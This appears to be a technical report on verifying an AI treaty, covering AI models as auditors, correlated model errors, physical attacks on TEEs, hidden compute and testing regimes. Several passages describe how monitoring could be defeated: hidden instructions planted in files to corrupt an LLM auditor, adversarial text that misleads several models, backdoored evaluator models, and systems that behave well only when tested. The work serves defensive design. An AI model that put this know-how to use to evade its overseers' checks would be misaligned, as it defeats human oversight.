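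The rarity of shared failures still gives some protection. If only one input in a billion defeats all the verifiers, a blind search will take about a billion attempts, and a random record that confuses them does not help a state that wants to run a particular banned request. But after one success, the state may be able to adapt the trick to any request, and all the verifiers would then pass it every time.

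The parties can make rehearsal less useful if each prepares many approved versions of its verifier's software and draws one at random for each check, after the data centre has committed to its records. Suppose the two foreign verifiers drew different programs from the 48 that Ron and colleagues tested, and the attacker had found an input that defeats the 16 with identical failures. If the other 32 handled that input correctly, it would defeat both verifiers with probability 16/48 × 15/47, or about 11%. The covert influence campaign in the earlier example, which an audit would pick about twice a year, would then have about a 1% chance of escaping both times.

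## Using AI models as verifiers

Some audit questions have exact answers, such as whether a replay matches the record or whether a model is on the approved list. Whether a conversation served a banned purpose is a matter of judgement, and two careful readers could disagree. Cankaya also treats the decision to approve a new model as a matter of judgement. Verdicts can depend on context as well, since one of Cankaya's sample rules forbids helping unapproved users with dangerous biology or chemistry, so the same answer could be allowed for one user and a violation for another.

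Cankaya expects a treaty's verifiers to screen millions of workloads a day, which is too many for people to judge, and every human reader would also see the inspected party's secrets. Keyword filters are fast, but a cheater who knows the filter can choose other words. Cankaya therefore proposes that language models do the screening inside the auditing environment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests using a language model to review AI chips' logs for disguised workloads.

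*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a capable model could serve as the trusted third party between two sides that distrust each other, provided that it keeps no memory and its inputs and outputs are strictly limited. Rival states that used such a model would again depend on a single evaluator. They can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same model, but nobody can tell from reading its billions of weights whether its developer trained it to pass anything that contains a secret phrase. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem.

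### An auditor with four permitted answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives the most detailed design. A language model, the auditor, runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and can list, search and read the inspected party's private files. The inspecting party's AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them to the auditor one at a time. The auditor may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, and an ordinary program blocks anything else, so the inspecting party never sees the reasoning. With four possible answers, each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions per session keeps the leak to at most 80 bits.

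That cap is reasonable for a company protecting its source code but loose for rival states, since four sessions could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Rowstron suggests also having the inspected party approve each question before the auditor answers it, which would rule out questions such as whether the first bit of a key is 1. A treaty could also fix the questions in advance and release only one overall verdict.

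The inspected party could hide instructions to the auditor in its files. Rowstron's design doesn't prevent this, but it preserves the evidence. The inspected party commits to all its files before the audit, and both sides sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads. This deters only a cheater who expects someone to check the record later, and a successful trick produces a clean verdict, which gives nobody a reason to check. The inspecting party can ask the auditor whether the files contain hidden instructions, but those instructions may have corrupted that answer too.

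Rowstron tested a prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the auditor. The prototype only imitated the TEE, and it sent what it read to an outside provider, which no treaty party would accept. Each audit covered five broad questions and took about 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron then repeated the audits, giving the inspecting party's agent the wrong paper each time. Two of the questions compared the code with the paper, and all 42 answers to them were correctly "no".

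The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it seemed complete and tested, was of production or prototype quality, and had correct cryptography. Changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Eight of those were about the cryptography, which sounds like the most factual of the three questions. In one case the auditor first judged a codebase complete, although a separate coding tool with full access found only empty skeletons in place of the program.

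If two runs of one model differ on 29% of questions, three runs could split on as many as 43%, because any split among three runs involves at least two differing pairs (3 × 29% / 2). Requiring unanimity would be unworkable at that rate.

### An inspector that reads telemetry

Hausenloy and Li built an inspector around Anthropic's model Claude. According to Cankaya, the inspector reads a record of a chip's power use, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that support the verdict. In the demonstration, it classified workloads as training or inference and estimated the size of the model being run. The confidence level and signals would help investigators, but they should stay in the auditing environment because they would make honest verifiers' reports differ and leave room for hidden data.

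Verifiers may not need a language model to detect hidden training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an ordinary classifier trained on more than 1,400 labelled records of 152 workloads, 59 of which were training runs disguised as something else. Such a classifier is small and easy to run identically on every verifier. But even one that was right 98% of the time would make about 200 mistakes in 10,000 checks, too many for its verdict alone to support an accusation.

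Telemetry also can't reveal a forbidden use. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's activity to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. An inspector that sees only telemetry can help find undeclared training, but only one that reads the text can catch an approved model doing banned work.

### One shared model or several different ones

The parties then have to choose which model reads the text. If every verifier runs the same model with the same settings and random seed, exact replay makes their verdicts identical, so any disagreement points to a faulty device. But all three verifiers will then make the same mistakes. If each party brings its own model, the mistakes may differ, but honest verifiers will disagree whenever their models judge the text differently, and refereed delegation can't settle those disagreements.

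One solution is for every verifier to run the same panel of different models. With three verifiers and three models, there are nine verdicts. The verifiers must all report the same verdict for a given model, and if they don't, a device is at fault. If the models disagree with one another, all the parties can see that they differ in judgement, and a separate rule can deal with that. Running three models instead of one triples the computing. It also puts every model on a rival's machine, so the parties would probably choose models whose weights are already public.

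A panel is worth the expense only if its members make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
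|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, measured | 60% | 42% |

Sharing a developer raised the agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

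This measure suits verdicts that can be wrong in many ways, such as a list of suspect records. With pass or fail, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the parties need to know how often the judges err on the same records. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of this called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

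"Observed" is the share of records on which the two judges are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. If two judges are each right 90% of the time, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the observed share is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A k of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means they always coincide.

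Goel and colleagues extend this into a measure that also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. They then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and grade averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The judges were grading correctness, not looking for banned uses, but the result is still a reason not to choose an inspector that closely resembles the model it inspects.

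Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. But in the earlier experiment with contest programs, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had fewer failures in common. Both findings can be true, because a stronger pair of models makes fewer mistakes in total, while a larger share of those mistakes may coincide. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, so the parties would have to measure the overlap again for the models they intend to use.

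### Counting the independent judges

A correlation can be turned into an effective number of judges. Suppose n judges each give a score, every score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

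Five judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 1/ρ.

| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last column comes from a task that needs judgement. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. On average, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because an odd human rating makes every model seem to err in the same direction. The 60% agreement on Helm can't be used in this formula because it is not a correlation.

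The formula describes averages, while a unanimous rule depends on how often all the judges are wrong at once. For two equally accurate judges, k is the same as the correlation between their errors. If each misses a share q of violations, both miss

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two judges each miss 10% of violations (q = 10%) and their errors are independent, 1% of violations get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Correlated judges also disagree less often, on 9% of violations instead of 18%, so anyone who tracked only disagreements would think the system had improved.

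The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one honest conversation in 1,000. In an audit of 10,000 records a day, it would raise 10 false alarms daily, while the covert influence campaign in the earlier example turns up about twice a year. If a second, independent judge had to confirm each flag, a false alarm would get through about once in 100 days. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, about five would get through each day.

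### Misleading inputs and copied verdicts

These figures describe ordinary inputs, but a cheating state would look for inputs that produce worse results. Text crafted to mislead one model can also mislead others, including models from other developers, so the inspected party could test such text on public models in its own laboratory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the same danger for simple classifiers, where a cheater can keep modifying a workload until the classifier accepts it, though the changes may make the workload less efficient.

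The parties can use the earlier defences against rehearsal here too, by choosing the panel after the data centre has committed to its records and by screening stored records again when new models appear.

If models on a panel see each other's verdicts or reasoning before voting, some may simply follow the others, leaving the panel with fewer independent judges than it seems to have. Discussion might correct some honest mistakes, but it could also let a mistaken or sabotaged model mislead the rest.

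The models should therefore seal their verdicts before anyone compares them, as the verifiers do, and should not see each other's reasoning or the results of past audits. Rowstron's auditor likewise keeps no memory between sessions, so an attack on one audit can't carry over to the next.

### Dealing with split verdicts

The small effect that Kim and colleagues measured suggests that choosing models from different developers will not reduce shared mistakes much by itself. The parties would do better to test candidate models on the same labelled records and pick those with the lowest error consistency. They could also add a judge that works differently, such as a classifier that looks at patterns across many accounts instead of reading single conversations.

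Verifiers split less often on narrow questions. When Rowstron had the auditor answer six simple questions about the system's own code, such as whether any file imported a particular library, all six answers were correct. A treaty could replace "Does this conversation serve a covert influence campaign?" with "Does the user ask for posts in the names of several invented people?" People could also check the answers more easily. But a state can read the list of questions and word its requests to avoid them, so the panel still needs at least one broad question. A "yes" to that question would lead to a review instead of an automatic fail.

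Human reviewers can then decide the cases on which the models split. Cankaya cites Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use Claude, as a precedent. Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but by design it does not trigger enforcement automatically. A mixed team could read the disputed conversation inside the auditing environment and release only a verdict. The team would see some users' private data but no model weights, so the inspected party would risk less than in an inspection of its servers. The work is manageable only if splits are rare. In an audit of 10,000 records a day, a 1% split rate would mean 100 conversations to read, and Rowstron's 29% would mean 2,900. The team also would not see the cases that every model got wrong, which are 5.5% of violations in the example above.

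The rule for sending cases to the review team also has to guard against cheating in the choice of models. If a review required every model to flag the case, the inspected party could nominate a model that never flags anything. If one flag were enough, the inspecting party could nominate a model that flags everything, and its reviewers would read far more of the rival's traffic than the treaty intended. The parties could let any one model trigger a review but give each party a quota, and count a case against a party's quota when only its model flagged it. The case would no longer count if the reviewers confirmed a violation.

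## Finding the failures that all verifiers still share

Different chips, separately written programs and panels of AI models all make verifiers less likely to be wrong together. But they still check the same records against the same rule in the same building. If something they share is wrong, they can all agree on a wrong verdict. To find such failures, the parties can follow a record from the data centre to the verdict and ask at each stage what all the verifiers depend on.

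| What the verifiers share | How it could cause a wrong, unanimous verdict | Would anything show? | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Banned work never enters the records | Not to the verifiers, though power or memory use might look odd | A second source of evidence |
| The written rule | It permits something harmful or defines a term badly | No | Example cases with agreed answers, outside review |
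| The approved screening program | A bug or an unsigned setting clears every record | No | Planted violations, signatures that cover settings |
| Common components | One flaw corrupts every replay in the same way | Only if the effects differ | Tracing designs and code to their origin |
| The building and its power | One disturbance hits every device | Usually, as a missing result | Separate supplies, filters |
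| Installers and guards | They connect every device to a false source | Not if the false records are consistent | Mixed teams, repeated checks of the wiring |

### Work that never enters the records

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how a data centre could submit perfect records and still hide work. A TEE can attest to the program it runs, but the machine's operator could start a second isolated environment beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. The declarations could then appear to account for every chip while 1% of the capacity did something else. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden share is

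10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate, it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. To rule this out for a year, the parties would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the capacity, or all but 0.03% with 100,000 chips.

Cankaya's network taps record traffic instead of relying on what each program attests. But the design assumes that the monitored servers can communicate only through tapped links, and a signal sent by radio or along a power cable would bypass them. Cankaya thinks it is much more achievable to hold such channels below about 1,000 bits per second than to eliminate them. At that speed, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But the same limit could let through the whole covert influence campaign from the earlier example, because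 text is far smaller. The campaign makes 10,000 requests a day. If each answer has 500 tokens of 17 bits, the answers come to 85 million bits a day, and the channel can carry 86 million.

A second source of evidence would help, and Cankaya suggests timed memory challenges, in which a device requests a random piece of the data that a server claims to hold. The server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The parties could also fill a server's memory with random data and query it to confirm that nothing else fits. That takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

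### Data centres that nobody declared

No release rule can catch a computation in an undeclared data centre, because nobody submits it to a verifier. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large scattered collections of chips, as a separate goal of verification. This search matters more as the verifiers improve, because a state that can no longer cheat in its declared data centres has more reason to build a secret one.

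In the earlier deterrence example, the state holds back only if its chance of being detected is at least 17%. The verifiers add nothing to that chance when a site is hidden, so the whole 17% has to come from whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say these sources can address every goal of verification, with satellite images as a supplement.

They add that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Suppose a secret site needs 200 people, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, which is just enough to deter the state. If the site needs only 50 people, the chance is about 5%. A government would also choose its most loyal staff and threaten them, so the real figures could be lower.

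Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the parties could also compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres. A gap would give intelligence agencies a reason to look for the missing chips, though it would not reveal where they were.

### The rule and the program that applies it

Verifiers can apply a rule perfectly and still miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can confirm a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, someone still has to establish that this limit addresses the risk. A badly defined term has the same effect, as happened with the docked spacecraft in the satellite catalogues.

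Because the verifiers would all agree, the parties have to look for such mistakes in the text of the rules. They could attach example records with agreed verdicts to each rule. People who did not help draft the rule could then look for harmful conduct it allows and harmless conduct it forbids.

The screening program has a similar weakness if the parties install one jointly approved version on every verifier. Both rivals sign the program, but their signatures don't protect anything outside it. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that a hash of a program proves little if an optional feature, a start-up option or a setting in the surrounding system can change what the program does. In the auditing environment, an unsigned setting could switch off one of the screening tests on all three verifiers. The parties should therefore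 sign the settings, models and reference lists as well as the program, and the verifiers should reject any setting the parties haven't signed.

The verifiers also share the device that sends them their inputs. Cankaya notes that a transmitter has to produce the light before a splitter can copy it. The transmitter can't forge a signed program or a record whose hash the inspecting party already holds. But if it supplies unsigned information, such as today's date, an error in that information will reach every verifier.

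### Ariane 5 and parts with a common origin

The first Ariane 5 rocket left its course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two units that measured its movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4, which accelerated more slowly. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, and the conversion failed. The backup shut down first, and the active unit failed in the same way 72 milliseconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

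The official inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the designers had planned mainly for random hardware failures. An identical backup protects well against those but not against a mistake in the software.

A program that handles an error badly is more dangerous than one that crashes. If three verifiers crashed on the same record, the missing result would at least start an investigation. But if their shared screening software skips any record it can't read and then reports a pass, an unreadable record will get a unanimous pass. Verifiers should therefore return "no result" after any error.

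Products from different companies can also share a flaw because they started from the same code. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, which stores encryption keys. According to Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability*, chip makers work from official reference code for this module. Intel researchers reported a flaw in that code, and AMD confirmed that its version was affected. TechSpot reports that the flaw could let an attacker with elevated access read sensitive data or interfere with the module. Two verifiers with processors from different suppliers might both have this flaw.

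The same can happen with a protocol. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how a user's computer confirms that it has connected to a genuine TEE. The team tried seven ways of tying the TEE's proof to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The problem affects products from two separate companies, Meta and Edgeless Systems. To show that verifiers are independent, the parties therefore have to trace where each supplier got its designs, code and protocols, not just list the suppliers.

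### Physical attacks on TEEs from several chip makers

TEEs are a particularly clear example of a weakness shared by different companies' products. Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The table shows which companies' products they affected. SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and Confidential Computing is Nvidia's name for the protected mode of its AI chips.

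| Attack | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | SGX on third-generation Xeon | None reported | None reported |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SEV-SNP | None reported |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | SEV-SNP, including on Zen 5 | Confidential Computing, through Intel's attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX and TDX | SEV-SNP | None reported |

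The Intel generations listed for the 2025 attacks come from Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), the researchers behind that attack, conclude in their paper *TEE.fail* that it affects nearly all server TEEs on the market. After breaking Intel's attestation, they could run AI work outside any protection and still pass Nvidia's check. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed the most recent attack in *DDRop* in September 2026.

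Both companies say their products are not meant to stop such attacks. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, and it says the same about another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in its existing processors. It also advises anyone who relies on these products to understand how the machines are physically protected.

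For a treaty, that advice weakens the case for buying TEEs from several chip makers. The inspected party owns the building, and if getting past the guards lets it reach all the machines unobserved, their failures are not independent. A verifier with an Nvidia accelerator and an Intel processor may not be independent of an all-Intel one either, because the researchers defeated Nvidia's protection through Intel's.

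Using chips from several makers still helps against flaws specific to one design. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that AMD fixed with updates to its own processors from November 2025. Until then, a verifier built on another company's processor would have given an independent answer. With side channels, it is harder to tell whether a flaw is specific to one design. When researchers published a side-channel attack on Intel's TDX, AMD responded in *TDXRay* that the attack revealed no new vulnerability in AMD products. But its reason was that it already knew of leaks of this kind and did not promise to prevent them.

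### The building, its power and its guards

Cankaya's design depends on physical security, though not on TEEs. Cankaya expects the whole auditing environment to fit into as few as three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre. Housing the verifiers so close together also exposes them all to the same fire, flood or power cut. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

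A power cut is unlikely to make three different devices reach the same wrong verdict, and the parties would notice the missing results. But a party that controls the electricity could attack more subtly. Gloria Z cites Plundervolt, an attack in which researchers manipulated a processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed its keys. Power cables can also carry data out of the room. Separate supplies with filters and batteries would reduce both dangers, but Cankaya has not settled how to power the room securely.

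Installers and guards matter even more, because every cross-check assumes that the cables run where the plans show. If the installers connect the network taps to decoy servers that do only permitted work, every hash will match, every replay will succeed, and three honest verifiers will correctly pass every record while the real servers run whatever their owner likes.

Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the perimeter, everyone who enters, and what they touch. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts and seals, and check who made each device. The inspected party could make bribery harder by requiring inspection teams to have members from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The same precaution would make sense for installers, whose work Cankaya has not yet specified.

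The parties can also test the wiring. The inspecting party picks a server at random and has it process a harmless request containing a new random number, which should then appear in the records from the expected tap. If 1% of the servers bypass the taps, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that the data centre can't recognise a test and route it through the expected tap.

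### Planting violations

That wiring test plants an input with a known answer and checks whether the expected result comes out. Planted violations test the whole system in the same way, and they can expose a mistake that all the verifiers share. The comparator can't do this, because it checks only whether the verdicts match.

Test violations should enter the system where real ones would. A test team could open ordinary accounts and ask an approved model to write propaganda about an election in an invented country. The request would be harmless, but the program should flag it. Other tests could use an unapproved model, add undeclared requests to a batch or send results around the taps. Handing finished records to the verifiers would not test whether the taps record everything.

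In the earlier example, a daily audit picks 10,000 out of 17 billion requests, so it would almost never choose a planted one by chance. The inspecting party would therefore have to add the planted records to its random sample. Neither the verifiers nor the data centre's operators should be able to tell which records were planted.

The testers should also commit to a list of the planted violations before the audit begins. Otherwise, they could drop the ones the verifiers missed, and the inspected party could claim that a real violation was part of the test.

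By the 3/n rule, if the verifiers catch all of 300 planted violations, the parties can be 95% confident that the verifiers miss fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. If they catch all of 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. The limit applies only to the kind of violation planted, so catching 3,000 variations on one propaganda request shows little about how well the verifiers detect hidden training.

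### Injecting faults

Planted violations test the verifiers when they are working normally. To see what happens when they aren't, testers use fault injection, deliberately breaking one device, then each pair, then all three, and finally the things the devices share.

| Injected fault | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| One verifier returns a wrong verdict | No result, and an investigation begins |
| Two verifiers return the same wrong verdict | No result, and an investigation begins |
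| All three return the same wrong verdict | None: the false verdict gets out, so testers see whether any other evidence exposes it |
| One verifier tries to send extra data | The data stays in the room |
| One bit of a record changes | Every verifier rejects the record |
| Someone adds an unapproved model to the approved list | Every verifier rejects the list because the signature no longer matches |
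| Both parties sign a list that contains a mistake | None: only a planted violation can reveal it |
| The power fails | The parties notice the missing result before the deadline |

Three verifiers can fail in seven combinations: three single verifiers, three pairs and all three together. Testing each combination with ten kinds of fault at five points in a check would take 350 runs, which the testers could automate.

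Tests should cover more than single faults, since two matching faults were enough to defeat the majority vote in SAFER PATH. A unanimous rule should block the result in that case, and a test would show whether the engineers built the rule correctly. For the two rows with no correct outcome, the test should measure how long the error goes undetected.

### Differential fuzzing

Injected faults cover only problems the testers have thought of. To look for others, testers can use fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of random inputs. In differential fuzzing, they give the same inputs to two systems, or to one system at two different times, and compare the outputs.

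Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, tried this on equipment for nuclear inspections. Their method is for an inspector who has to hand a radiation detector to the host before using it. The inspector first runs the detector with a secret sequence of random settings and records the results. After the host returns it, the inspector repeats the same sequence. If nobody has tampered with the detector, the two sets of results should match except for random variation.

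The test system had a sodium iodide detector, similar to the one in TRIS, and a small caesium source. Each sequence consisted of 100 measurements of 30 seconds. Vavrek and colleagues compared each pair of measurements over 1,024 energy channels with the formula

χ²/ν = (1/1,024) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ), for j = 1 to 1,024

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j the first and second time. The result should be about 1 if the differences are random, and larger if something has changed.

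They then tampered with a software library in two ways, without changing the measurement program. Both changes would let a host remove some material from a warhead without the detector registering the loss.

| | Clock-triggered change | Count-triggered change |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Added 10% to the counts between 2 and 3 pm | Added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value |
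| Random settings | Clock time from 1 to 4 pm, pulse width and gain | Pulse width and gain |
| Alarm threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Alarms before tampering | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Alarms after tampering | 38 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The 38 alarms are close to the expected number, because about a third of the random clock times fell between 2 and 3 pm. In the other test, Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold, probably because the detector's response had drifted between the two sequences. They attribute the single false alarm to the detector starting up.

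Both attacks were relatively easy to find because the random settings could trigger them. If the clock-triggered change had worked only during one minute of the three hours, 100 random times would have had about a 43% chance of hitting it. Vavrek and colleagues also describe a change that activates only when the detector recognises plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, so tests with caesium would never reveal it.

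The method suits AI verifiers better in one respect, because an exact replay should produce the same bits every time, while radiation measurements vary at random. The testers therefore wouldn't need a threshold. Vavrek and colleagues warn that fuzzing may be of little use with information barriers, which typically output only one to six bits. A pass-or-fail verdict is just as uninformative, so the testers should compare intermediate hashes inside the room. They should also compare computing time, which Vavrek and colleagues suggest could reveal tampering that requires extra computation.

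They could make three comparisons with the same random records:

- **Between the verifiers.** A difference reveals a mistake or a change that affects only some of them.
- **With each verifier's earlier results.** A difference reveals tampering since the first test, even if all three have changed in the same way.
- **With answers that the testers already know.** This can reveal a mistake that all three have had from the start.

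The inputs should include strange but valid records, such as huge batches, empty answers and the last day of a leap year. The Ariane inquiry found that nobody had tested the measuring units with Ariane 5's expected flight path, and that such a test would have exposed the fault.

### Independent attack teams

Random inputs are a poor substitute for an intelligent opponent, so the parties also need teams that try to get a false pass, trigger a false accusation, cause a leak and run a computation undetected. Each team should have the full design, the source code and a replica to practise on, because Cankaya assumes that a cheating state would have them too. At least one team should include guards and installers, since attacking the wiring may be easier than attacking the code.

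A state's own experts are probably the best people to attack the system, but if inspections are reciprocal, the state may prefer to keep any weakness they find secret and exploit it. Teams from other countries have less reason to hide what they find, and a public reward could attract people whom neither government controls.

Two teams that work separately also allow a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. If one team finds n₁ weaknesses, the other finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

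N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20, and they have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to miss the hard ones, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same inputs, so the true total is probably higher.

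### How much a clean test proves

When the verifiers catch every planted violation, testers can estimate how often they would miss a violation, but only for violations like the planted ones. An attack team's failure to find a way in gives no such estimate. It shows only that people with certain skills failed in the time they had, and a state with more people, money and patience might succeed.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the system can recognise that it is being tested. Vavrek and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. A rigged verifier could behave well during the acceptance tests and change later, so planted violations should continue for as long as the treaty does. No test inside a declared data centre provides evidence about an undeclared one.

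### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer could apply the criteria below before the system goes into use. The numbers follow from the examples above, and the parties would adjust them to fit their own treaty.

| Area | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Shared dependencies | A written list names everything that serves more than one verifier, with a test or an outside check for each entry |
| Missing work | Unexplained computing could not reach the treaty's limit within a year, which means less than about 0.3% of a 10,000-chip data centre for a limit of 10²⁴ operations |
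| Wiring | Test requests from 300 random servers all appear at the expected taps |
| Planted violations | The verifiers catch all of 3,000 in each major category, half of them written by each rival |
| False alarms | Each verifier handles 300,000 honest records without a mistake |
| Injected faults | No fault in one or two verifiers releases a wrong verdict or any extra data |
| Fuzzing | The testers can explain every difference, and repeat the test after installation |
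| Attack teams | At least two separate teams have finished, and no known route to a false verdict or a leak remains open |
| Hidden data centres | Intelligence agencies assess them separately, and nobody counts the verifiers' results as evidence |

If the system fails a criterion, the engineers should fix the cause and the testers should repeat the test with new material. Otherwise the engineers may fix only the cases they have seen.

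Acceptance should also lapse when something on the list of shared dependencies changes. Ariane 5's measuring software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed because the new rocket was different. In a data centre, a new type of accelerator, a revised definition of a banned use or a different guard company could cause a similar failure. After such a change, the parties should repeat every test it might affect before they rely on another unanimous verdict.
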